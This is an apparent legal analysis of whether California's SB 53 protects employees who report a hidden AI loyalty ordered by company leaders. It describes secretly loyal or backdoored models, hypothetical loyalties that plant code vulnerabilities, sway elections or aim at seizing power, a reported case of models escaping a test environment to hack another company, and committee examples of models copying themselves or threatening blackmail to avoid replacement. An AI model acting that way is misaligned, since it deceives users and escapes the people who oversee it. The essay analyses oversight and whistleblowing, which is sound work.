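# Whether California's SB 53 protects employees who report a hidden AI loyalty ordered by company leaders

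## Hidden loyalties and what SB 53 protects

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a California law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that train these models to publish information about how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules.

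In its findings, the legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers behind SB 53. Researchers have also begun to worry that a company's leaders could order staff to train a model that secretly works for those leaders. It is unsettled whether SB 53 protects an employee who reports such an order. No court has ruled on the question, and there seems to be no published analysis that applies SB 53 to hidden loyalties.

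### What counts as a hidden loyalty

A hidden loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately trains into an AI model to advance a particular actor's interests, without telling the model's users, the businesses that build products on it (its operators) or the auditors who inspect it. Researchers also call this a "secret loyalty". The actor who benefits, called the principal, could be a government, a company, a politician or a single executive.

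A loyalty must be both intended and concealed to count as a hidden loyalty. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended and resulted from what the model had learned about its own origins. If that account is right, Grok 4 had no hidden loyalty, because nobody set out to train one. If a company announces that its model will recommend the company's own products, that model has no hidden loyalty either.

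Hidden loyalties vary in how widely they activate and how freely the model then acts. A loyalty may activate only on a particular password or in a particular situation, or in any conversation or task that offers an opening. The model's actions can then range from a single fixed response to whatever it judges would serve the principal best. A model with a narrow loyalty takes limited actions under set conditions, while one with a broad loyalty looks for its own opportunities and chooses its own actions. Mixtures are also possible. For example, a model could examine every conversation but do only one thing, such as leave a rival's name out of a list.

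Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models, rank related threats by sophistication. They put systematic political bias at the bottom because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. Backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code, rank higher. Models that scheme for an attacker across many situations without a trigger rank highest. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time lacked the awareness and agency for this but might soon have both. SB 53 sets its thresholds by the size and kind of harm, so whether a loyalty can kill people may matter more in law than how sophisticated it is.

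Narrow loyalties, at least, already exist in the laboratory. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models with a narrow loyalty to a politician, and outside audits mostly missed it.

### Why an order from the top is a special case

Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states, terrorist organisations, insiders and misaligned AI agents among the likely attackers. They recommend defences including access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to catch insider threats. These measures keep out people who have no business in the training process and record what everyone else does.

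Access controls and logs constrain a chief executive much less. A company's leaders decide who may work on training, what the training should achieve and which tests a model must pass before release. They also hire, and can dismiss, the people who run the access controls and read the logs. Leaders who want a loyal model don't need to break in, because they can order the work and call it confidential product work.

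Unless the leaders can do the technical work themselves or hand it entirely to AI, they still need an employee to prepare the data, run the training or sign off the tests, and that employee may work out what the order is for. If outside auditors are likely to miss the loyalty and the internal checkers report to the principal, an employee willing to speak may be the best chance of finding out about it. Davidson and colleagues, whom Lamerton and Roger cite, see models that are secretly loyal to the heads of institutions as one of the main risk factors for a coup carried out with AI.

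### How SB 53 is built

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added material to three state legal codes. The part in the Government Code concerns a public computing cluster and is unrelated to hidden loyalties.

The transparency chapter is Chapter 25.1 of the Business and Professions Code. Among other duties, it requires companies to publish a safety framework, report incidents and make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is titled the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, though people often use that name for all of SB 53. The whistleblower chapter is Chapter 5.1 in the part of the Labor Code on employees' protections against their employers.

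Both chapters apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

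Each chapter has its own definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The wording is nearly the same, but there are differences:

- The transparency chapter's definitions refer to a "frontier model", which must exceed the 10^26 threshold. The Labor Code's refer to a "foundation model", which need only have broad training data, general-purpose output and the ability to adapt to many tasks.
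- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, can be a critical safety incident in both chapters if it leads to death or bodily injury. In the Labor Code, property loss is enough.
- The transparency chapter defines property as "tangible or intangible". The Labor Code chapter contains no definition of property.

The difference between "frontier" and "foundation" means that once a company is a frontier developer, a danger from one of its smaller models can count under the whistleblower chapter, even though most of the transparency chapter does not cover that model. Leaders of such a company could not avoid the whistleblower chapter simply by keeping their loyal model small.

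A general provision at the end of SB 53 requires courts to construe the law liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which helps an employee when the wording is open to more than one reading. Another makes the law inapplicable where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer, which could become important for models used by the federal government.

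The relevant parts of the statute have not changed. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* lists the whistleblower chapter's definitions as last updated on 1 January 2026, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed SB 53 as current law on 17 November. The overview also describes two newer California laws on AI audits, but neither requires developers to undergo one, so employees remain an important source of information about what happens inside these companies.

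### The two kinds of protected report

Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code protects two kinds of reports. The first is information that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The second is information that the developer has violated the transparency chapter.

Section 1107.1 protects an employee who reports a critical safety incident only if the information also points to a catastrophic danger or to a violation. The term "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event, most of which involve actual harm. It also determines who is a "covered employee", namely someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. And because frontier developers must report these incidents to the state, failing to report one is a violation that an employee can disclose.

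Serious events can fall outside these definitions. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without triggering any of California's disclosure rules. OpenAI disclosed the episode voluntarily and then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

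The danger category is the bigger change to California law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees who report violations of law but not those who report dangers that break no law. This matters for hidden loyalties because it is far from obvious that training a model to favour somebody is illegal in itself.

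Only covered employees can rely on the danger category. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53, because the general statute protects them and SB 53 expressly leaves that statute intact. Contractors generally have neither protection, though the Institute thinks that some who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. An earlier version of the bill did protect contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

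### What "catastrophic risk" means

Everything in the danger category depends on this definition. In the Labor Code, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on a very large scale, to which a frontier developer would "materially contribute" by developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model. The harm must be the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or else more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must arise from a single incident in which at least one of these three things is true of the model:

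- it gives "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would, if a human had done it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft (which covers theft by false pretense);
- it is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

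The California Legislature then excluded three sources of risk. The first is information a model outputs that is also publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of equity is not property damage, so a collapse in a company's share price does not count toward the billion dollars in property damage.

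All of these elements must be met. A foreseeable risk to exactly 50 people falls short, and so does a risk to thousands unless the model would be doing one of the three listed things. The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths unprecedented and contrasts it with New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. It also worries that employees will stay silent because the harm from a novel AI risk is hard to calculate. That worry seems fair here, since an engineer may know exactly what a model has been trained to do but have very little idea how many people it could hurt.

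The employee does not have to prove that the catastrophe would happen, though, because the law defines a catastrophic risk, not a certainty. The definition covers developing and storing a model as well as using it, so an employee could make a protected report before the company releases the model to anyone.

When company leaders have ordered the loyalty, most of the difficulty is in interpreting the phrases about oversight and control. A model that obeys a secret instruction does what some people at the company want while deceiving everyone else. Whether it acts without meaningful human oversight, or evades control, depends on whose oversight and control the phrases refer to.

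### Whom an employee may tell

Section 1107.1 protects disclosures to four kinds of recipient:

- California's Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue.

The list does not include journalists or the public. According to the Institute, the section does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives the companies' incident reports, although an employee can report a violation of law there under section 1102.5. "Federal authority" is undefined, and the Institute doubts that it necessarily includes members of Congress.

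When company leaders give the order, the internal half of this list loses much of its value. The "person with authority over" the employee may be the executive who gave the order, or somebody who answers to that executive. Colleagues with the power to investigate work for the same people. The law would still protect an internal report, but the report might mainly warn the principal. The Attorney General and the federal authorities look safer, unless the principal has influence there as well.

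Large frontier developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports and give the person who reported monthly updates. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. This exception is well suited to reports of a loyalty ordered by a leader, but if several leaders are involved and the employee knows of only one, the others still receive the report. The Institute adds that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to find out who made an anonymous report.

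The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a danger or a violation. The Institute regards this standard as friendly to whistleblowers because an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. The anonymous internal process requires only a good-faith belief, so an honest employee who lacks reasonable cause can use it but has no retaliation claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes them.

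The sources differ somewhat on whether reports made outside the company are confidential. The Institute finds no requirement that reports to outside bodies be anonymous or confidential. However, covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, officials must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential during the initial review of a call. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from California's public records law, but the Attorney General may still pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

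A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. A confidentiality agreement that forbade the employee to tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger would violate this rule. An employee who sues must first show that the protected activity more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. Courts can order temporary relief while the case continues and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. The Institute puts the state's fine for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, so a large company probably has more to fear from the employee's lawsuit.

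### Which companies the law covers

No authoritative public list of frontier developers exists. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known ones, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI a large frontier developer. No complete count seems to have replaced that one.

The true number is almost certainly higher. The Institute's count leaves out Anthropic, which in December 2025 described itself as one of the "frontier AI developers" and published a compliance framework for SB 53. An undated article from Brookings, a think tank, estimates that the law covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That estimate deserves caution because the article also says that no existing model meets the computing threshold, which would leave few companies covered. CalMatters (2025), a California news outlet, gave Google and OpenAI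 as examples of companies whose employees the law protects.

The confusion arises because, as the legal publisher JD Supra points out, few companies have said publicly that they passed 10^26 operations. SB 53 does not require them to disclose this. The transparency report for a new model must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, among other things, but not the computing power used in training. JD Supra also cites a projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

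On this evidence, OpenAI and xAI are covered, and Anthropic treats itself as covered. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are likely candidates, but there is no public confirmation that they are covered. Coverage may change. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November (Singer et al., 2026), treats which companies such laws should cover as one of the choices California still has to make. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the thresholds by 1 January 2027.

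Whether a frontier developer counts as large matters only somewhat to an employee with something to report, because the ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers. The company's revenue determines whether it must offer the anonymous internal process and whether it has additional transparency duties that an employee might report it for breaching.

### Five test cases

Whether SB 53 protects a report will depend on what the loyalty makes the model do. The five hypothetical cases below range from mild to extreme. In each one, the leaders of a frontier developer order the loyalty, and a covered employee has good evidence that they did.

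1. The chief executive orders a model that slants its answers towards the executive's own opinions on politics, regulation and business rivals. It behaves normally on every other subject. The outward behaviour might resemble Grok 4's in July 2025, except that here somebody intended it and hid it.

2. The leaders want a particular candidate to win an election. In the weeks before the vote, a chatbot with millions of users describes that candidate more favourably, gives the other side's campaign staff weaker help and discourages some of its users from voting.

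3. A coding model plants weaknesses in the software it writes for certain customers, such as a competitor or an electricity company, so that the leaders can exploit them later. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a similar scenario, in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a coding agent and thereby gains access to financial, military and industrial systems. In this case the company corrupts its own product.

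4. The model refuses to help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer network, with one exception: it drops its safeguards for the principal. Everyone else, auditors included, sees an ordinary, cautious model. It may do nothing harmful for years, until the principal asks.

5. The leaders train a broad loyalty into a model that government agencies and the armed forces use, with the aim of seizing power. Nobody has scripted its actions. It looks for openings and might hold back an intelligence warning, delay an order or steer a promotion towards an official who favours the leaders. Governments already rely on AI enough to make the case worth considering: Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

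## The case that an ordered loyalty falls outside the catastrophic-risk definition

An employee in any of the five test cases could honestly call the model dangerous, but the danger category protects that report only if the danger results from a "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it. There is a good case that many ordered loyalties do not qualify. The definition covers three kinds of conduct, and secretly serving company leaders is not one of them. Some loyalties lead to conduct on the list, such as a cyberattack, but the law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. That seems a strange description of a model carrying out company leaders' orders.

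The argument from the list is hard to answer, but the argument from oversight applies to only some ordered loyalties, depending on how closely the leaders supervise what the model does.

### Three kinds of conduct and no others

Under the Labor Code definition, the harm must arise from an incident involving a foundation model "doing any of the following", and the three items listed cover weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and evading control. Nothing in the wording presents these as examples, and the list has no final item for other conduct of similar gravity.

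The California Legislature used "including" elsewhere in SB 53 to introduce examples. The word appears in the findings, just before the dangers behind the law. Even within the list, the item on crimes covers theft, "including theft by false pretense". Courts often treat such differences in wording as deliberate.

The law firm Mayer Brown presented the three items as the whole definition in *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). Another firm, Goodwin, wrote that the definition "includes scenarios such as" these, which would leave room for more, but those words do not appear in the statute. Goodwin also contrasted catastrophic risk with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

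The list does not include bias, propaganda or the concentration of power. It covers deception only as theft by false pretense, which means lying to obtain someone's property. A model that flatters its developer's chief executive or misleads voters may do great damage, but it does not usually take anyone's property that way. The danger category therefore does not cover the slanted answers in case 1, however many people read them, unless the model is evading its user's control.

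These omissions are unlikely to be an oversight. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, warned that much of the population could become susceptible to the message of "a handful of powerful actors". It also quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, who had written that whoever controls powerful AI might use it to silence critics, spread propaganda and pursue goals that may be "contrary to public wellbeing". Those uses are close to the reasons a company's leaders would want a hidden loyalty. Legislators had this analysis when they passed a definition that mentions none of these dangers.

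The committee also explained why the bill covered these three kinds of conduct. A group of experts convened by Governor Newsom, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, had advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies already posed. According to the committee, each kind of conduct once required expert knowledge and no longer does. Newspaper owners, by contrast, could slant information to suit themselves long before AI.

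It seems right that newspaper readers can compare one paper with another, while a loyal model could adjust its message in millions of private conversations. But that difference is a reason for the legislature to add to the list. A court cannot add to it, even under the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally, which would only let a judge read an existing item generously.

No state agency can extend the list either. The Department of Technology must review the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it can only recommend changes to them. In November 2026 the Governor of California proposed mandatory safety standards, wider incident reporting and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The headline proposals do not include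 a change to the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Orders as human direction

A loyalty that leads to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft involves conduct on the definition's list. But the model must also be "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a condition that applies to cyberattacks as well as to the four crimes. A model with an ordered loyalty does not seem to be acting alone, because people chose the loyalty's aim, paid for the training and expect to benefit from what the model does.

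The Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as covering only the dangers of loss of control and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its view, the definition excludes the risk that a model will commit a cyberattack, murder or theft at a human's direction, "no matter how large the scale". If that is right, an employee who learns that the chief executive has trained a model to attack a competitor's network cannot use the danger category based on the attack alone, even if it would cause billions of dollars in damage.

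The weapons item supports this reading. It covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance", so it applies even when a human wants the weapon and directs the work. The legislature could have included assistance with cyberattacks too. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of *SB 53* (2025), the bill then covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about autonomy. A model that breaks into networks on company leaders' instructions is assisting them, but the final text on cyberattacks does not mention assistance.

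Treating the two situations differently also makes sense. An executive who orders a break-in is probably committing an ordinary crime, and California's general whistleblower statute already protects an employee who reports one. When a model attacks someone and no human intended it, there may be no crime to report. On this view, the legislature gave employees new protection where they had none and left human crimes to the older statute.

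The older statute does not cover every case, however. An employee may discover the loyalty during training, months before the model attacks anyone, when it may be unclear which law, if any, the company has broken. The danger category would be most useful then, because it covers risks as well as completed harms.

### When the oversight has to happen

The Institute describes the excluded attacks as ones that a human has "directed", but the definition does not contain that word. It refers to oversight, intervention and supervision, and a person can direct an act without doing any of these while it happens. For example, someone who releases a self-spreading computer virus has directed an attack but does not supervise the virus as it spreads.

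Whether the exclusion covers an ordered loyalty depends on when the oversight has to take place. The leaders intervened when they ordered the loyalty and had their staff train it into the model. If that is enough, the exclusion covers every ordered loyalty. But if somebody has to be supervising the model when it carries out the attack, the exclusion will not cover many ordered loyalties.

The wording favours judging oversight at the time of the attack. The phrase about oversight describes the model's "conduct", which here means the cyberattack or the crime. The transparency chapter also requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, so there, at least, oversight means checks that operate while the model is running. People choose the training data and aims for every frontier model, so if training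 counted as oversight, no model would ever act without it, and the item on cyberattacks and crimes would cover nothing.

A defender of the narrow reading could accept this and make the more limited claim that training counts as oversight of an attack only if the trainers intended it. The definition would then cover accidents but not deliberate attacks. But coverage would depend on what the leaders intended, whereas oversight, intervention and supervision are things people do to keep an activity in check.

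The more limited claim also has the odd result that better evidence of an order would weaken an employee's case for protection under the danger category. For example, an employee might foresee a far more destructive version of the July 2026 break-in by two OpenAI models, which Constantin reported. The danger category could protect a warning if nobody at the company wanted the break-in, but would not protect the same warning if the chief executive had secretly trained the models to carry it out. Nobody would be watching the models in either case.

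It is hard to see why the legislature would have wanted that, especially since its findings list both "malicious uses" and malfunctions as sources of catastrophic risk. The findings are not decisive, however, because the item on weapons could by itself explain the reference to "malicious uses".

### Approving each attack and setting a standing aim

Suppose a chief executive has a model trained to break into competitors' networks. Before each intrusion, the model sends the chief executive a plan naming the target, method and likely damage. The chief executive reads each plan, sometimes removes a target, and can stop an intrusion partway through. This is oversight, intervention and supervision in the ordinary sense of those words. The Institute's reading seems correct in this case, and the item on cyberattacks does not cover the intrusions, however much damage they cause.

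The employee's lawyer might argue that a wrongdoer's approval is not "meaningful" oversight, because oversight is meant to prevent harm. The rule of liberal construction gives this argument some support, but it is not the most natural reading of the word. "Meaningful" oversight most naturally means real supervision rather than supervision in name only, and this chief executive provides it.

Now suppose the chief executive instead has the model trained with a standing aim of weakening the company's competitors whenever it can do so unnoticed. The company sells the model as a coding agent. A year later, while doing routine maintenance for a firm that runs payment systems, the model finds that a competitor depends on the same software and decides to launch an attack. The chief executive doesn't know about the attack until it is in the news.

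No human chose the target, the method or the moment, and nobody who knew about the attack could have stopped it. The payment firm's engineers may have been reviewing the model's code, but they could not supervise an attack that the model was hiding from them. The only other human involvement was an order and a training run a year earlier. It is hard to call that oversight of the attack, so the argument for exclusion is weak here.

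Many arrangements would fall between these two:

- An executive who approves two hundred plans in a morning without opening them is supervising in name only.
- An executive who reads a weekly summary and can shut the model down has some oversight. Whether it is meaningful may depend on whether the summary arrives before the attacks or after them.
- A loyalty that activates on a password needs a person to supply the password, which looks like a human intervention. If the model then works alone for days, the intervention covers only the start.
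- A loyalty that activates whenever the model sees a competitor's code needs nobody to be present, even though a person chose the trigger in advance.

Leaders who want secrecy have reason to give the model a standing aim rather than approve each attack, because each request for approval leaves a record that an employee or auditor might find. Leaders who are willing to approve every attack also have less need for a hidden loyalty, since they could directly instruct a private copy of the model with its safeguards removed. A trained loyalty is useful largely because the model acts on it without further instructions, often while working for someone else. The exclusion is therefore likely to be weakest for broad loyalties, in which the model looks for its own opportunities to act.

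An employee relying on the danger category would therefore need evidence about supervision as well as about the order. Training examples that reward the model for picking its own targets, or a design document with no approval step, could give the employee reasonable cause to believe that the model would act unsupervised.

### What counts as human oversight elsewhere in California law

SB 53 does not define "meaningful human oversight". The closest thing to an official explanation is the committee's September analysis, which linked the danger of AI crime to models' ability to operate "with minimal or no human prompting". Its example was a model that autonomously finds and exploits weaknesses in software. A model with a standing aim fits that description well. But the committee was explaining what models can do, and did not say how much supervision would take a model outside the definition.

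The nearest legal definition in California seems to come from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), whose rules on automated decision-making apply when a business uses a technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the test for such involvement in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Littler, an employment law firm, describes this to employers as "meaningful human involvement".

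The chief executive who reads and approves each plan would pass this test, but an executive who approves plans unread would fail it, because the test requires analysis as well as authority. With the standing aim, there is no reviewer. The test applies to each decision, so a person who set up the system a year earlier does not count as involved in what it decides today.

California legislators used the idea of human oversight in a similar way in SB 947, a bill on automated management that they approved in 2026. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the bill would bar employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers, and would require human oversight and verification when employers use AI to help with such decisions. A manager would be unlikely to meet that requirement just by having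 approved the purchase of the software.

These comparisons support measuring oversight at the time of the harmful act, but a court would not have to follow them. The privacy rules refer to "involvement" rather than "oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the CPPA said it had tailored its definitions to the purposes of the state's consumer privacy law. The privacy rules also set out how much involvement is enough, while SB 53 requires that there be no meaningful oversight. An executive who reads the weekly summaries might therefore fail the privacy test and still exercise enough oversight to keep the model outside SB 53's definition.

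### Whether a narrow definition is a clearer one

The main policy argument for a narrow definition is certainty. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made this argument in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in its September analysis. They asked for a "brightline threshold" so that everyone would know when an employee should report a developer's activities. They argued that people may disagree significantly about what counts as a risk in research and development. They preferred California's existing whistleblower laws, which they described as tied to illegal acts.

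A closed list provides some of this certainty. An employee who finds that a model slants its political answers can see that bias is not on the list and look for another form of protection before speaking. The company also has a better idea of which reports it may not punish. Under an open-ended definition, a disagreement about whether a model's answers unfairly favor a politician could become a lawsuit about catastrophic risk. People often disagree about political neutrality, so it is reasonable to want to avoid such lawsuits.

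The trade groups called the bill's terms subjective even though the version they were writing about already contained the three items on the list. The Institute for Law & AI, which wants stronger protection for employees, similarly complains that the harm is hard to calculate. The two sides want opposite remedies, but they agree that people will struggle to tell what the definition covers.

Both have a point. An employee can tell from the list what kind of conduct counts, but the scale of the harm is much harder to judge. The employee may also have to predict how closely the chief executive will supervise the model, which the chief executive has every reason to hide.

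The Institute's rule about human direction would at least remove that last difficulty for an employee who had proof of the order. They would know that the attack could not bring their report within the danger category, though knowing this would not encourage them to come forward. By contrast, the Governor's working group had suggested that legislators consider protecting reports on a wider range of activities than violations of law, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from fields such as cybersecurity.

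The "reasonable cause to believe" standard reduces the problem for an employee with sound reasons for an estimate, but it helps less when the employee has no way to make one. Uncertainty also puts the employee at much greater risk than the company. A company that cannot tell whether a report qualifies can choose not to punish the person who made it, while an employee who guesses wrong may lose their job and have no claim under SB 53.

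## The case that a hidden loyalty evades its user's control

The third kind of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Unlike the item on cyberattacks and crimes, this one has no condition about human oversight, so it can apply however closely the leaders supervise the model. An employee could argue that a model with a hidden loyalty evades its users' control because it pretends to follow their instructions while working for somebody else.

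No commentator seems to have defended this reading in print, but an employee's lawyer would probably argue it, and the statute supports it more than the usual summaries suggest. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shortens the statute's item on evading control to "evading developer control", and the Institute for Law & AI shortens it to "escape human control". Neither summary mentions the user, and under either one a model that obeys its developer's leaders would seem to be under control.

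### What "or user" adds

SB 53 doesn't define "control" or "user", so a court would start from the ordinary meanings of the words. Evading something usually means escaping it by skill or trickery rather than by open defiance. Controlling a model means being able to direct, correct and stop it. A business that sets up an AI agent, gives it instructions and limits its permissions appears to have this control. But if the agent has a hidden loyalty and conceals its actions, the business has no reason to correct or stop it.

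Another provision of SB 53 covers deception of the developer alone. One kind of critical safety incident involves a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring, so deceiving only a user does not qualify. In the definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, the California Legislature added "or user", and courts generally assume that added words have a purpose.

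A company's lawyer could reply that "or" sometimes works like "and". For example, a child who leaves school "without the permission of a parent or teacher" has permission from neither. Read the same way, the law would cover a model that evades the control of its "developer or user" only if neither of them controls it, which would exclude a model that serves the developer's leaders. California courts sometimes read "or" this way. Alexi, a legal research service, quotes a 1983 appellate decision saying that the choice between "or" and "and" depends almost entirely on the context and the law's purpose.

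The context favours "either". "Evading" differs from "without", because a teenager can evade one parent's control while doing what the other parent wants. Requiring a model to evade both would also produce a strange result. A model that escaped its developer's monitoring to serve a terrorist would fall outside this item, because the terrorist, as its user, would still control it.

### Why a court might read the phrase broadly

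California courts start with a statute's words and stop there if the words are unambiguous. If the words allow more than one reasonable interpretation, judges look beyond them for the meaning, as Raphael, a California appellate justice, explains in *Ambiguity Times Three* (2025). "Evading the control" of a user can reasonably be read in more than one way, so a court would probably also consider SB 53's purpose.

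The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally "to effectuate its purposes" matters most here. In its findings, the Legislature describes whistleblower protections as "key instruments to increase transparency" and cites a need to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks. An employee may be the best chance of exposing a hidden loyalty, so a reading that protects the employee serves those purposes fairly directly.

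The whistleblower chapter is also part of the Labor Code, which California courts read in favour of employees even without a special instruction. The leading recent case is the California Supreme Court's decision in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023). A bartender complained to a nightclub's owner that she had not been paid for three shifts. The owner fired her and threatened to report her to immigration authorities. A lower court held that the general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, did not protect her complaint, because "disclosing" meant revealing something new and the owner already knew he had not paid her.

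The Supreme Court disagreed. Liu found dictionary definitions of "disclose" that do not require the listener to be unaware of the facts. He also considered the statute's history and its purpose of encouraging employees to report wrongdoing, and repeated the rule that courts "liberally construe" the Labor Code to protect employees. SB 53 takes its list of internal recipients from section 1102.5, so the decision should also help an employee who confronts the executive who ordered a hidden loyalty.

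Courts read other protective laws in a similar way. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court (American Standard, Inc.)*, the state sued 16 makers and distributors of drinking-water faucets that allegedly contained lead. The manufacturers argued that California's law on toxic discharges did not cover what their faucets released into tap water. The California Supreme Court held that it did, relying on both the law's language and its purpose.

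These cases help the employee but do not settle the matter. The bartender's case concerned how an employee may report wrongdoing, whereas the phrase in SB 53 describes what an AI model must do before a risk counts as catastrophic. The phrase also appears in the transparency chapter, where companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A court would be reluctant to give it one meaning for employees and another for companies. If the broad reading is right, the safety frameworks that large frontier developers publish must also address the risk of models evading their users. That seems a sensible requirement, but a judge may hesitate to impose it through a whistleblower's lawsuit.

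### Runaway models and obedient ones

In its findings, the legislature named three dangers that closely match the three kinds of conduct in the definition, with "loss of control" in place of evading control. If evading control means the same thing as loss of control, it may cover only models that have escaped human direction altogether. A hidden loyalty ordered by company leaders is close to the opposite, since the model does what those leaders want.

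The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave examples of loss of control in its September analysis. One system learned to drive in circles and crash in a boat-racing game because this earned more points than winning. Another model copied itself to avoid replacement, and a third indicated it would blackmail an engineer for the same reason. Nobody had asked for the behaviour in any of these examples. The committee also classed loss of control as a malfunction and, elsewhere, distinguished "misuse" risks from "model evasion" risks. An executive who orders a hidden loyalty, by contrast, is misusing a model that works as planned.

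This is probably the best evidence for the narrow reading. The employee's lawyer would answer that the legislature used the words "loss of control" in the findings and in one kind of critical safety incident, but not in the definition of catastrophic risk, where it chose different words and mentioned the user.

Even "loss of control" has no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed definitions from AI research, government and other industries and found no consensus. Some definitions support the company:

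- The International AI Safety Report, an expert review quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to systems operating "outside of anyone's control". A model that obeys its principal is not outside everyone's control.
- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception as a possible cause, but leaves open which humans must lose that ability.

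Other definitions support the employee:

- A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes a system that pursues goals different from those intended by its "designers or operators". A model could match its designers' intentions and still meet this definition because of what its operators intended.
- *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents, defines loss of control by the boundaries that the operator sets. An agent loses control if it takes an action the operator has not authorised, the action changes something outside the agent, and no safeguard stops the change. What the developer wanted is irrelevant.

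None of these definitions binds a California court, but they make it harder to claim that experts use the idea only for runaway machines.

The committee also warned in its analysis that frontier models might "commit crimes, deceive users, or evade control" in ways that earlier technologies could not. The employee's lawyer could point out that the committee had the deception of users in mind when it explained the definition. The company's lawyer could respond that the committee listed deceiving users separately from evading control, as if they were different things. The company has the stronger argument, though a passing phrase in a committee analysis is weak evidence of what both houses of the legislature meant.

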